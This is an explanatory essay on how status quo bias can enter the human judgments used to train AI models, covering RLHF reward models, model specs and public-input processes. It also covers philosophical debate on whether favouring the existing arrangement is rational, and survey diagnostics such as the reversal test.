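# Detecting status quo bias in the human judgments used to train AI

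## How human judgments are collected to train AI

Companies that build AI models train them partly on human judgments. People pick the better of two answers, rate how harmful requests are, or answer surveys about how a model should behave, and the developer turns their responses into a training signal or a written rule. These judgments can be biased towards whatever arrangement is already in place. Psychologists and economists have studied this tendency, called status quo bias, since the 1980s, mostly in choices about money and consumer goods, and philosophers later proposed tests for detecting it in moral arguments. The same tests suit the judgments used to train AI, since most of the tests need only more than one version of a question.

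### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. At that stage it continues the text it is given and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gave the right name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders.

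Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers have people choose between answers, then train a model to imitate those choices. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned preference models. OpenAI's paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) made the method a standard way to train chatbots.

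The developer first trains the model on sample conversations until it can follow a request. The model then writes two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator (a person paid or asked to give such judgments) picks the better one. Many thousands of these choices make up the preference data. From them the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their two scores:

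P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of about 0.4 gives it a 60% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The language model then writes new answers, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm shifts the language model towards higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the annotators' choices, so those choices guide the training either way.

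Suppose a company keeps users' chat logs for 30 days, and someone asks a chatbot how long the company should keep them. Answer A defends 30 days and answer B argues for ten. If 60 of 100 annotators pick A, the reward model learns to score A about 0.4 higher than B. But suppose 15 of those 60 picked A only because 30 days is the existing rule, and would otherwise have picked B. Without that influence, B would have won 55 to 45 and scored about 0.2 higher than A. The recorded choices don't show this influence, and the reward model learns only from those choices, not from the reasons behind them.

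Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that this procedure assumes each annotator has a preference, the task captures it, and pooling annotators who disagree recovers the true signal. They think these assumptions hold fairly well where one answer is plainly better than the other. But on abstract or value-laden questions, people often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question makes salient, and a reward model may then learn the effects of wording instead of values. They also measured inconsistency in two existing datasets. A question about chat logs is one of the harder cases, because few people have a settled view on it before they are asked.

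RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows text prediction. Lambert lists two other parts, training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, as in mathematics. Human preference matters most where no such check exists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the company still uses workers from data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores developers on openness, gave Anthropic no credit for disclosing the instructions it gives these workers. Earlier Anthropic papers had printed some instructions, but the Stanford researchers could not tell whether they were still in use. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the questions put to workers mention current practice.

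### Harm ratings, surveys and written principles

Some datasets collect ratings instead of comparisons. In PluriHarms, one of the datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, people rate harm on a 100-point scale. Annotators giving a rating have no other answer to compare with, so they must supply their own standard, and the easiest one to think of is often whatever people do now.

Developers also bring values into training through documents. Those in several countries now publish a "model spec", a description of how a model ought to behave, though Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, find little independent guidance for writing one. Anthropic's is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), and the company aims the later stages of training at the values in it. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and the company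 says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it trains models towards the document and evaluates them against it. As part of the evaluation, OpenAI has people label sample answers as compliant or noncompliant, and uses the labels to check the scoring guides that an automated grader applies.

These documents stay fairly close to the present. OpenAI usually aims the Model Spec "somewhere around 0-3 months ahead of the present", so that it describes intended behaviour without drifting far from what models can already do. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the October 2026 version rests on five values, including honesty and human agency, and has a new section on how to follow social norms. Norms are by nature already in place, and following one may be sensible or courteous even if the norm itself is not a good one.

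Some developers ask the public what the documents should contain. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 American adults to choose rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes how participants voted on rules already on the list or added their own. The organisers curated the results into 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's existing set, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023). The researchers then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, and compared the two in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). With so few steps between voting and training, any bias in the votes could affect the model's behaviour.

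For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to twenty prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their rankings. OpenAI generated three of the answers to represent different realistic opinions and took the fourth from GPT-4o, a model already in public use. A reasoning model, the Model Spec Ranker, ranked the same answers according to the written rules. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

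OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed rule changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported those changes. Internal reviewers adopted some proposals and put off or rejected others. OpenAI acknowledges that it chose the prompts itself, recruited only people who could read English, and never showed participants the final proposals.

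The ranker's earlier training on data related to human preferences also weakens the 80% figure as evidence of considered agreement. OpenAI thinks this training probably influences how the ranker interprets the rules. If participants and the ranker both favour familiar behaviour, they will agree more often for that reason.

AI developers also run surveys for purposes other than training models. In November and December 2025, Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI, and it treats the results as a baseline for tracking opinion. A bias in such a survey would mislead readers and policymakers even if the results were never used for training.

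### Where the status quo can enter

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as "an inappropriate (irrational) preference for an option because it preserves the status quo". Under this definition, a respondent who compares several periods for keeping chat logs and chooses 30 days for good reasons is not biased, even if 30 days is the current rule. The definition also requires the preference to be inappropriate, and people disagree about when favouring the status quo is a mistake. The neutral term "status quo effect" is therefore useful for what an experiment can measure directly, which is any shift towards an option when the question presents it as the status quo, whether or not the shift is a mistake.

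Bostrom and Ord also separate liking from judging. A person may grow fond of a mug for no reason and make no error in keeping it. Someone judging which policy has better consequences cannot cite their own fondness in the same way, although other people's fondness may count among the consequences. Annotators do both kinds of work, often in one session. A developer needs only their likings when it asks which of two greetings sounds friendlier, but it needs their judgment when it asks how long a company should store private conversations.

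The status quo is the arrangement now in place, and the default is what happens if nobody acts. For the chat logs, both are 30-day storage as long as the rule continues. If the rule were due to expire at the end of the year, and the company would then keep logs indefinitely, the status quo would still be 30-day storage but the default would be indefinite storage. The Model Spec uses "default" in a compatible sense, for what the model does when neither the user nor the developer has stated a preference.

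One source of status quo bias can be the practice that respondents are asked to judge. A survey might ask whether keeping chat logs for 30 days is acceptable, without mentioning that any company does this. Respondents who know the rule have lived with it and seen no disaster, but they have to imagine a 10-day or 90-day rule. A favourable answer may reflect the merits of 30 days or only the fact that the rule already exists.

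A question can also name the current option, as in "The company now keeps logs for 30 days. Should it keep them for 10, 30 or 90?" Another version could describe a new company that has to choose among the same three periods, with none labeled as current.

The wording of a question can introduce the status quo even when no option is labeled as such. If a company now stores logs for 30 days, "Should the company cut storage by 20 days?" and "Should the company keep logs for ten days?" describe the same policy, but the first presents it as a loss. People tend to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Bostrom and Ord regard this tendency, known as loss aversion, as one source of status quo bias. They give the example of credit card companies, which lobbied for shops to call the difference between cash and card prices a "cash discount" rather than a "credit card surcharge". The difference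 was the same under either name, but "cash discount" made the card price the point of comparison.

A lean of this kind distorts one set of results in an opinion poll, but training can spread it much further. If annotators reward answers that defend 30 days, and do the same for existing rules on other subjects, then defending the existing rule may itself come to earn a high score. The model could go on recommending such rules to people who are designing new ones, years later or in countries that never had them. Those users could not tell that the advice began as one period's habit, and might take it for a considered value. Developers are aware of this influence in general. OpenAI writes that "the defaults of a model are powerful" in explaining why it wants public input on them.

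### Random assignment, arms and confounds

One person's answer to one question rarely shows whether the status quo influenced it. A diagnostic is a question or experiment designed to reveal that influence, and many diagnostics compare the answers to two versions of a question. Each version, together with the group that sees it, is called an arm. The researcher randomly assigns respondents to the arms. With enough people, the arms will be alike on average in age, politics, attitude to privacy and even traits nobody thought to measure, so a sizeable difference in their answers must come from the difference between the versions.

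Suppose 1,000 people answer the chat-log question, 500 in each arm. In the arm that describes 30 days as current, 60% choose it, compared with 45% in the arm without the label, so the status quo effect is 15 percentage points. With groups of this size, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about six points, so a 15-point gap is strong evidence of a real effect. With only 50 people in each arm, chance could easily produce a gap that large.

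Bostrom and Ord describe a well-known experiment in which students filled in a short questionnaire and were randomly assigned a reward, either a decorated mug or a large Swiss chocolate bar. Everyone could then swap. About half the students should have received the reward they liked less, yet about 90% kept what they had. Random assignment rules out differences in taste between the groups as an explanation. However, Bostrom and Ord do not count the experiment as proof of bias, because attachment to a new possession can explain the result.

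In a survey of Californian electricity customers, one group had much more reliable service than the other. Customers in both groups chose among six combinations of reliability and price, one of which the question designated as the status quo. In the high-reliability group, 60.2% chose their own combination and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable one. In the low-reliability group, 58.3% chose their own combination and 5.8% chose the more reliable service. Status quo bias could explain why most customers in both groups kept what they had, but the groups already differed before the survey. Households used to steady power may have bought equipment that depends on it, and households used to cuts may have learned to cope. A confound is a difference like this one, which offers a rival explanation because it accompanies the difference under study.

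Random assignment removes confounds caused by differences between respondents, but not those caused by differences between the versions of the question. Respondents who are told that 30 days is the current rule may infer that somebody chose the period with care, or that a change would mean rebuilding the company's storage system. The rebuilding would be a transition cost, a one-off cost of moving from one arrangement to another, and it can be a good reason to keep the current rule. Researchers address this by stating the cost of switching in the question. In an investment study that Bostrom and Ord cite, the version with an existing portfolio stated that the tax and broker's commission on any change were insignificant, and an option still became much more popular when it was the status quo. A chat-log survey could likewise state that all three periods would cost the company the same, including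 the cost of switching. If the gap between the arms then shrank from 15 points to 5, beliefs about cost would account for most of the original effect.

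## When favouring what exists is a mistake and when it is reasonable

Stating the cost of switching rules out one reasonable explanation for a status quo effect, but an effect that remains may still not be a mistake. In the mug experiment, about 90% of the students kept the gift they had received at random, perhaps only because they had grown attached to it. People find an item more desirable as soon as they own it, which psychologists call the endowment effect. A student who now prefers the mug to the chocolate is right to keep it.

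An ethical judgment, by contrast, aims to be correct. Someone assessing whether a town should replace its old library must weigh the residents' attachment to it, and can misjudge that attachment. Bostrom and Ord mention evidence that people overestimate how long emotional reactions last. So someone might expect decades of regret when the residents would get used to a new library within a year or two.

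A status quo effect is a bias only if the question calls for a judgment that can be wrong and respondents give the status quo more weight than it deserves. Philosophers disagree about how much weight it deserves. Some think the fact that an option is already in place never counts in its favour. Others think it can be a reason to keep the option, or evidence that the option works.

### Nebel's argument that the preference can be rational

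In 1985 Coca-Cola replaced its classic formula with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind taste tests. Customers objected to losing the old drink, and the company later brought it back. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, by the philosopher Jacob Nebel (2015), opens with this story and argues that favouring the status quo is sometimes fully rational. Everyone accepts that the cost or risk of a change can be a reason to leave things alone. Nebel's claim also covers people who prefer something because it is the status quo and would stop preferring it if they learned that it was not. Nebel calls this tendency "status quo bias" without implying that it is an error.

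Nebel distinguishes two kinds of theory about what makes a preference rational. On subjective theories, people's reasons come from their other preferences, and nobody is irrational simply because of what they want. On objective theories, the reasons come from features of the outcomes. Economists often rely on subjective theories but also tend to regard status quo bias as irrational, so Nebel asks whether a subjective theory can show that the bias is irrational. Someone who holds such a theory can still criticise a preference for being uninformed or arbitrary.

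Better information would remove some people's preference for the status quo. A worker may stay in a badly paid job only because they don't know about other jobs. But economists have also found this preference where respondents seemed to know as much about the alternatives as about the status quo. A subjective theorist could add a rule that ideally rational choosers must not know which option is current. The preference would then disappear, but only because the rule assumes that being current is irrelevant, which is the point in dispute.

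The charge of arbitrariness fares no better, because a subjective theorist has trouble saying what "arbitrary" means:

- It could mean that nothing about the option counts in its favour. That is a claim about objective reasons, which subjective theories reject.
- It could mean that the preference rests on a strange distinction, as when someone dreads pain on every day except future Tuesdays. But the distinction between what exists now and what does not is no stranger than the distinction between oneself and other people, and most of us think it rational to prefer what is better for ourselves.
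- It could mean that the status quo began by accident. But a practice that began with a coin toss may have good reasons behind it today, and one that began for a reason may have outlived it.

Nebel concludes that subjective theories cannot plausibly condemn the preference. This could count against subjective theories rather than in favour of the status quo. If a theory gives little basis for faulting indifference to agony on future Tuesdays, it will miss many errors. Nebel also prefers an objective theory, and the positive half of the argument depends on one.

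That half relies on a principle that the philosopher G. A. Cohen defended in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011): people have reason to preserve valuable things that exist, even when they could replace them with things of equal or greater value. If Cohen is right, someone who prefers the status quo because it contains such a thing has a real reason to do so. That reason lasts only as long as the thing does, so the preference can depend on what currently exists and still be rational. Nebel explains what follows from the principle but does not argue for it, so the conclusion is only as strong as Cohen's case. The principle also would not cover every popular status quo. Nebel doubts that it covers the original Coke, which people do not usually value for its own sake.

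### Cohen's defence of existing value

Cohen, a Marxist philosopher, defended a conservative attitude without conservative politics. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates this attitude with a case in which Michelangelo could make an even more beautiful statue, *Eve*, but only by destroying *David* and reusing its rare material. On Cohen's view, we should keep *David*, because someone who would exchange it for a small gain in beauty values only its beauty and not the statue itself. Cohen also thinks people can value a thing because of their own relation to it, as a bride may keep her wedding dress even if she could replace it with a finer one. His third, less developed idea is that people should accept some things as given and not try to reshape everything to suit themselves.

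Cohen accepts that a large enough gain can justify replacing what exists, though people should still regret what they lost, and he holds that justice always outweighs the bias towards existing things. He declined to say how much the bias should count otherwise, comparing philosophers to cooks who care more about a cake's ingredients than the proportions. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, replied that the relative weight of different values is a philosophical question too. Without that weight, someone interpreting a survey can use Cohen's principle to explain why a respondent would refuse a slightly better library, but not to work out how much better the new library must be before refusing it becomes an error.

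A deeper problem is that caring about particular things does not automatically favour the ones that already exist. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, gives the example of a painter who cares about individual paintings rather than the total amount of beauty, but might still destroy one of her works to make another. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, adds cases in which Cohen's principle seems to protect the wrong thing. Nobody has reason to preserve a sandcastle forever, or to hold on to a pleasant sensation when a better one is available. Nebel also imagines that All Souls, the Oxford college that Cohen wanted to preserve, has just become a Christian rock record label. Most conservatives would want the old college back, but Cohen's principle gives them some reason to keep the record label because it now exists.

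The blog essay *Against Conservatism About Value* objects more bluntly that people are known to favour the status quo irrationally, and that Cohen's principle turns this tendency into a theory. If so, our reluctance to give up *David* may come from the bias and cannot be used to justify it. The objection is strongest when people cannot say what they would lose and can cite only the fact that a thing exists.

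Several philosophers have tried to say what that loss is. Pugh and colleagues think that a shared history matters more than existence. If Michelangelo had finished *Eve* only a moment ago and could turn it into something better, far fewer people would object to that than to altering *David*. Quigley points to attachment, which grows with familiarity and is painful to break, and adds that being somewhat willing to settle for what one has makes for a happier life than constant striving. In a later paper, Nebel proposes instead that some things are worth caring about for their own sakes, and that we should preserve them when continuing to exist is good for them.

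If Quigley is right, the reason to keep a thing depends partly on who is attached to it. People who have used a library for years have a reason to keep it that a paid annotator in another country lacks, although the annotator should take their attachment into account. Attachment can also favour a change, as when people are attached to something already lost or to a house they have spent years designing but never built.

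### Existing practices as tested information

Another defence is that an arrangement's survival may suggest that it works, even though existing does not in itself make it good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservatism* describes conservatives as relying on experience and their rivals as exaggerating the power of theoretical reason. Liberty Matters' *The Value of Conservative Liberalism* (2020) quotes a version of this defence from the economist Dan Klein, who writes that established ways have survived "a historical process of selection and survival and adaptation" that reflects, very imperfectly, how well they function.

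*Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023), an essay in the journal *Voices in Bioethics*, makes a similar argument against Bostrom and Ord. It suggests that unease about change is an evolved form of caution, and that the reasons for a practice may become visible only after it ends. If so, people may be right to prefer the current arrangement even when they cannot explain why.

How much evidence survival provides depends on whether better practices are more likely to survive. Suppose a respondent knows nothing about storage rules and thinks 10 days and 30 days equally likely to be the better period. If the better rule is r times as likely to be the one in force, then learning that 30 days is in force changes its chance of being better from one half to:

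P(30 days is better) = r / (1 + r)

If r is 2, the chance rises to about 67%. If r is 1, survival is unrelated to merit and the chance stays at 50%. If r is one half because worse rules tend to suit whoever has the power to keep them, the chance falls to about 33%.

So the dispute is about the value of r, and there are good reasons to doubt that it is always above 1. The Liberty Matters essay points out that a practice, like a gene, may persist because it is good at spreading or maintaining itself, even if it harms people. Bad reforms also create interest groups that defend them. Ignorance doesn't automatically favour caution either, since people who know little about a reform may underestimate its benefits as easily as its dangers.

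The essay gives a different argument for caution, based on regression to the mean. A large change will on average move a society closer to the average of all human societies, so people in a society that is doing unusually well should presume against large changes, and people in one that is doing badly should favour reform. This gives some support to caution about overhauling a constitution, but very little to resisting a small change such as keeping chat logs for ten days instead of 30.

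Instinct is also a doubtful guide to that kind of question. *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* accepts that intuitions suit particular contexts and that people should not rely on them in macroeconomics or quantum physics. Data storage is closer to those subjects than to small-group cooperation, where the essay says moral feelings proved their worth.

### A cherished building, an unjust custom and an arbitrary rule

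If residents love their town's old library, Cohen and Quigley would both let them refuse an architect's offer to replace it with a slightly better one. But the residents need not refuse every alteration. Pugh and colleagues observe that All Souls could install electricity without ceasing to be what it is, but could not turn its chapel into a gym. Cohen would offer little support to a resident who opposed new wiring in the library just because it was new.

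Suppose a survey asks two groups to choose between an old library design and a new one. It tells the first group that the old library is already standing, and the second that both buildings are designs for an empty site. The old design would probably do better in the first group. That would be a status quo effect, but it wouldn't show bias, because only the first group has a building to lose and reasonable people could favour the old design for that reason.

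An unjust custom is different. Suppose only sons inherit land in some region. Cohen holds that justice outweighs the conservative bias, and Nebel adds that injustice has negative value, so the principle gives no reason to preserve the custom. Its age is also weak evidence of merit, because the men who gain from it may be the ones enforcing it. Even the daughters' approval would not show that the custom is just. The economist Amartya Sen observed that subjugated people may adapt their desires to their situation, and Nebel argues that a preference for being dominated is irrational because of what domination is like. Respondents may still reasonably regret losing something good that came with the custom, such as a family ceremony, but they are mistaken if they think the custom is fairer because it is in force.

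To illustrate an arbitrary rule, Nebel imagines a genie that offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost, reversing the signs and giving drivers vivid memories of driving on the right. Many people would say that Parliament then has no reason to prefer the left. The left-hand rule has lasted for generations, but that is little evidence of its merits, since any rule that everyone follows is hard to abandon. A preference for the left that persisted despite the genie's offer would look like a bias. So would car buyers' tendency to favour whichever colour an experimenter has arbitrarily made the status quo.

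A 30-day limit on keeping chat logs may be based on experience or may be arbitrary. If the company tried shorter periods and found that it could no longer investigate fraud, the limit is evidence that respondents should take into account. If an employee picked 30 because it was a round number, respondents have no reason to favour it. Few people value a storage limit for its own sake, so Cohen's argument barely applies. Respondents rarely know how such a rule was chosen, and a survey that told them would show whether they were treating the rule as evidence.

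### What people value now and what they would endorse on reflection

Whether a status quo effect should count as an error also depends on what the developer wants to learn. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 annotators favoured 30-day storage, 15 of them only because it was the existing rule. If the company wants to know how many people would be unhappy about a change tomorrow, 60 is the right number. The 15 do prefer the current rule, so removing them would make the record less accurate.

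The company might instead want to know what people would endorse after thinking it over. It could show the 15 people both versions of the question and ask whether the existing rule should make a difference. Suppose ten say it should not and switch their votes to 10 days, while five keep their answer because users have planned around the rule. The vote would then be 50 to 50. The company would overestimate support for 30 days, at 60, if it ignored the status quo effect, and underestimate it, at 45, if it subtracted the whole effect.

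Nebel's point about ideal choosers applies here. A researcher who corrects the data by removing all influence of the status quo assumes that the status quo should not matter, without finding out whether the respondents agree. The researcher has to ask them, or at least give them the chance to reconsider.

Reflection does not guarantee a correct answer, either. Landowners might think carefully about the sons-only custom and still endorse it. A survey of reflective values should report their view, but a developer that wants a fair inheritance rule should not adopt it. Bostrom and Ord apply the stricter standard of whether an ethical judgment is right.

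Recording present values is also difficult because some annotators have no view until they read the question. If an annotator first thinks about storage when reading a question that describes 30 days as current, the answer records a reaction to that description. The answer is still usable if the developer keeps the question's wording with it.

Preference data for a chatbot must often serve several of these purposes at once. A developer may want to know which answers users like today and also want the model to give sound advice on rules that do not exist yet. The same 60 votes can be good evidence of what users like but poor evidence of which advice is sound.

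### Loss aversion, mere exposure and system justification

Other tendencies can push answers towards the status quo, but they can also operate without it. Loss aversion depends on what people treat as their starting point, which is usually the status quo. But if a company has promised users ten-day storage, they may count staying at 30 days as a loss, and loss aversion would then favour the change.

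Mere exposure is the tendency to like something more after encountering it repeatedly. It could make people fond of a rule that ended years ago, but it cannot explain why an unfamiliar option gains support as soon as a survey labels it as current.

System justification is a motive to see the existing social order as fair, sometimes even among people whom that order disadvantages. It might lead a daughter to defend the sons-only custom, but it is unlikely to explain a preference for a car colour.

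## The reversal test as a survey question

The reversal test checks whether people who favour the current rule have weighed the alternatives. The researcher asks someone who rejects a change in one direction whether a change in the opposite direction would be good. If the person rejects that too, the researcher asks why the current rule is best.

### The local-optimum argument

Bostrom and Ord devised the test for a dispute about human intelligence. Some people think safely raising everyone's intelligence would do more harm than good, because people might get bored more quickly or invent more destructive weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask these critics whether safely lowering intelligence would do good, and expect nearly all of them to say no. Critics who say no are claiming that the present level is better than a slightly higher or lower one.

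The reversal test applies to any parameter, meaning a quantity that can go up or down. Someone who thinks that changing the parameter in one direction would have bad overall consequences then considers changing it in the opposite direction. If they think this would also be bad overall, they must explain "why our position cannot be improved through changes to this parameter". If they cannot, Bostrom and Ord write, "we have reason to suspect that they suffer from status quo bias".

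A graph could plot the overall goodness of the results against how long the company stores chat logs. The curve may rise and fall several times, but only a few points on it are peaks, or local optima, where a small move in either direction makes things worse. Almost everywhere else the curve slopes, so a small move in one direction would be an improvement. Someone who thinks that both 25 and 35 days would be worse than the company's current 30 is claiming that 30 is a local optimum. That would be a remarkable coincidence if nothing guided the company there, so it is fair to ask for a reason to believe it.

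The reversal test shifts the burden of proof but does not refute the status quo. Bostrom and Ord give the example of making everyone four inches taller, which would bring no obvious benefit. Clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people's present height, so one can reasonably reject a change in either direction. The test also places no burden on people who would welcome a change in the opposite direction, since they do not claim that the present level is best. The philosopher Michael Sandel, for example, opposes genetic enhancement but seems to think that parents already have too much influence over what their children are like.

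The US President's Council on Bioethics came closer to failing the reversal test. In a report on biotechnology, it worried that much longer lives might be worth less, and wondered whether people already live too long. It then said that it would not favour shorter lives and did not consider the present average ideal. Bostrom and Ord complain that the Council dropped the subject without explaining why both longer and shorter lives looked worse.

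### Raise, lower or keep

The simplest survey version offers three answers: "The company keeps chat logs for 30 days. Should it keep them for longer, for less time, or for 30 days as now?" Anyone who chooses 30 days is then asked why both a longer and a shorter period would be worse.

Pollsters have long used questions of the first kind. The US General Social Survey has asked since 1974 whether divorce should be easier or more difficult to obtain than it is now, and the codebook entry *divlaw* lists "stay as is" as a third recorded answer. The Washington Times (2004) reviewed 19 rounds of the survey, from 1974 to 2002, and found that "more difficult" was the most common answer in every round. This shows that respondents can reject a long-standing arrangement on a question like this. But the printed question names only the two changes, so people content with the law probably had to volunteer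 "stay as is", and the survey may have undercounted them.

People may also answer "keep" either because they think any change would make things worse or because they think a few days either way would make no difference. The researcher can separate these views by asking whether 20 days would be better than 30, worse or about the same, and asking the same about 40 days, with the two questions in random order. Only people who answer "worse" both times are claiming that 30 is better than both alternatives, and only they need to explain why.

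Their explanation has to show why both 20 and 40 days would be worse than 30. Privacy alone is a reason to reject 40 days, but it also favours 20 over 30, just as the need to catch fraud favours 40. A complete answer explains why the balance falls near 30. For example, nearly all fraud reports might arrive within four weeks, after which the logs are a privacy risk and of little use. The researcher should write the rules for judging explanations before reading any, since almost any reply can look adequate in hindsight.

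If someone rejects both changes and gives no adequate reason, the researcher can flag the judgment as possibly driven by status quo bias. The flag is only a reason to suspect bias, since people can be right about a rule without being able to defend it. A fluent respondent can also avoid the flag by inventing a defence for a preference that came from habit.

### How many "keep" answers are too many?

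Suppose 1,000 people answer the three-way question, and 700 keep the 30-day limit, 200 want a shorter one and 100 want a longer one. To judge whether 700 is a lot, the researcher needs to estimate how many people would have chosen about 30 days if it were not already the limit.

One crude estimate divides the range from 1 to 100 days into ten equal bands. If people's ideal periods were spread evenly across the range, about 100 of the 1,000 would fall in the band from 21 to 30 days. The excess is the number who chose to keep the rule minus the number expected:

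excess = 700 − (1,000 × 0.1) = 600

Chance cannot account for a gap this large. With an even spread, the count in any one band would fall between about 80 and 120 in 19 out of 20 surveys. But the figure of 600 depends heavily on the researcher's choices, as the table shows.

| Assumption about ideal periods | Expected near 30 days | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread, bands of 5 days | 50 | 650 |
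| Even spread, bands of 10 days | 100 | 600 |
| Even spread, bands of 20 days | 200 | 500 |
| 40% of people favour about a month | 400 | 300 |

The choice between a ten-day band and a five-day one is arbitrary. The even spread is also implausible, because people think in weeks and months, and many would name 30 days even if no company used it. The researcher can instead measure the spread by asking a separate group for its ideal period without mentioning any current rule.

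Even a well-measured excess is not a count of biased people, because respondents may share a reason for their answer. Suppose they all know about the four-week pattern in fraud reports, which points to a single band. If the company chose its limit without regard to fraud, that band would match the current rule only one time in ten. A general preference for whatever is current would produce a peak at 30 every time. The peak is then ten times as likely under status quo bias as under the shared reason, which is useful evidence but far weaker than if 600 people had to match the rule by separate coincidences. If the company chose 30 days because of the fraud reports, both explanations predict the same peak, and the survey result cannot distinguish between them.

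The follow-up question is more useful for identifying possible bias. Suppose 250 of the 700 give a reason that holds in both directions, 150 mention the cost of changing the system, and 180 have no real opinion. The remaining 120 cannot say why 30 is best or simply repeat that it is the rule. The researcher would flag 120 answers rather than 600. Some of the 250 may have made up their reasons on the spot, so 120 is not a reliable count of biased respondents either.

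Asking the 300 people who wanted a change for their reasons also helps. About 17% of those who kept the rule could not explain their answer. If the figure were also 17% among those who wanted a change, the problem would be that many people struggle to justify opinions about data storage, whichever way they lean. If it were only 5%, there would be stronger reason to suspect status quo bias.

### People who choose the middle answer

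The 180 people without an opinion are a familiar problem in survey research. A middle answer may attract people who have no view, as well as those who lean one way but would rather not work out which. Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014), in *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, investigated how often this happens. Their 2008 survey asked each of about 3,100 people in Britain one of three questions, on the performance of the European Commission, the importance of nanotechnology or the safety of genetically modified food. Interviewers then asked everyone who had chosen a "neither/nor" answer, such as "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied", what they meant.

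Only 16% of these people on the first question, 13% on the second and 25% on the third said they held an opinion right in the middle. Most of the rest had no opinion. In a second survey, the researchers put "don't know" on the answer card for half the people, but this did not make "neither/nor" any less popular. People who said they were interested in politics or science were more likely than others to hide a lack of opinion by choosing "neither/nor", perhaps because they felt they ought to have an opinion.

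These percentages probably overstate the problem for a "keep" answer. Sturgis and colleagues deliberately chose obscure topics, and they point out that "keep things about the same" is a position on the issue, unlike "neither agree nor disagree". They also review earlier experiments in which Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser offered a middle answer, such as keeping marijuana laws the same as now, to some respondents but not others. More people chose the middle when it was offered, but "don't know" answers fell by only about two percentage points on average, a difference that could have been due to chance. Most people who moved to the middle therefore came from the two sides, and the experiments could not show whether they were content with the law or were saving themselves effort.

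The wording of a middle option affects what choosing it means. Hoehne and Krebs (2020), in *Mismatching middle options*, distinguish indifference, which "neither/nor" suggests, from ambivalence, which "partly/partly" suggests. A respondent torn between privacy and fraud prevention is ambivalent about storage, and may well have thought harder about it than other respondents. Indifferent and ambivalent people can both choose "Keep it as it is", so that answer doesn't distinguish them.

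The position of the status quo answer can also affect how often people choose it. Bishop, Hippler and colleagues (1987), in *A comparison of response effects in self-administered and telephone surveys*, asked American and German students whether to build more nuclear power plants, close them all or run only the existing ones. In telephone interviews, the American students chose the existing plants more often when the interviewer read that answer last instead of second. The German students showed a 15-point gap in the same direction, though the groups were small and the result fell just short of statistical significance. On paper, where students could see all the answers at once, position made no significant difference. For a question about divorce law, it made no significant difference in either format, although Schuman and Presser had found an effect on that topic. Annotators who read questions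 on a screen are closer to the paper condition, but randomising the order takes almost no effort.

Some people who say "keep" have an ideal other than 30 days but don't think the difference is worth a change. If everyone ignored gaps of up to ten days, people with ideals between 20 and 40 would all keep the rule. With an even spread of ideals, that would be about 200 people instead of 100. To reach 700, everyone would have to ignore gaps of up to 40 days, and then nobody would ask for a shorter limit. In the example 200 people did, so the same tolerance for everyone cannot be the whole explanation.

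### Four ways to justify the present value

Bostrom and Ord consider four replies that someone might give after rejecting both changes. They think none succeeds as an argument against raising intelligence, but the replies fare differently when applied to how an AI system should behave.

The first appeals to evolution. Natural selection would have weeded out people whose hearts were too large or too small for their bodies, so the present ratio is probably close to a local optimum. Nothing like this has shaped a rule about chat logs, but a company may have tried several periods and kept the one that worked best. Bostrom and Ord's objections to the evolutionary reply carry over to this kind of trial and error:

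- The environment may have changed. A taste for sugar helped people when food was scarce and harms them now. A storage limit that suited people asking for recipes may not suit people discussing their health.
- The trade-offs may have changed. A larger brain once cost more food than people could spare. Similarly, a company may have set a short limit when storage was expensive.
- The search may have missed better options. Evolution cannot plan ahead, and a company may have tried only 30 and 60 days.
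- The process may have aimed at something else. Evolution favours reproduction over happiness, and a company may have tuned its rule for profit when the survey asks what is best for users.

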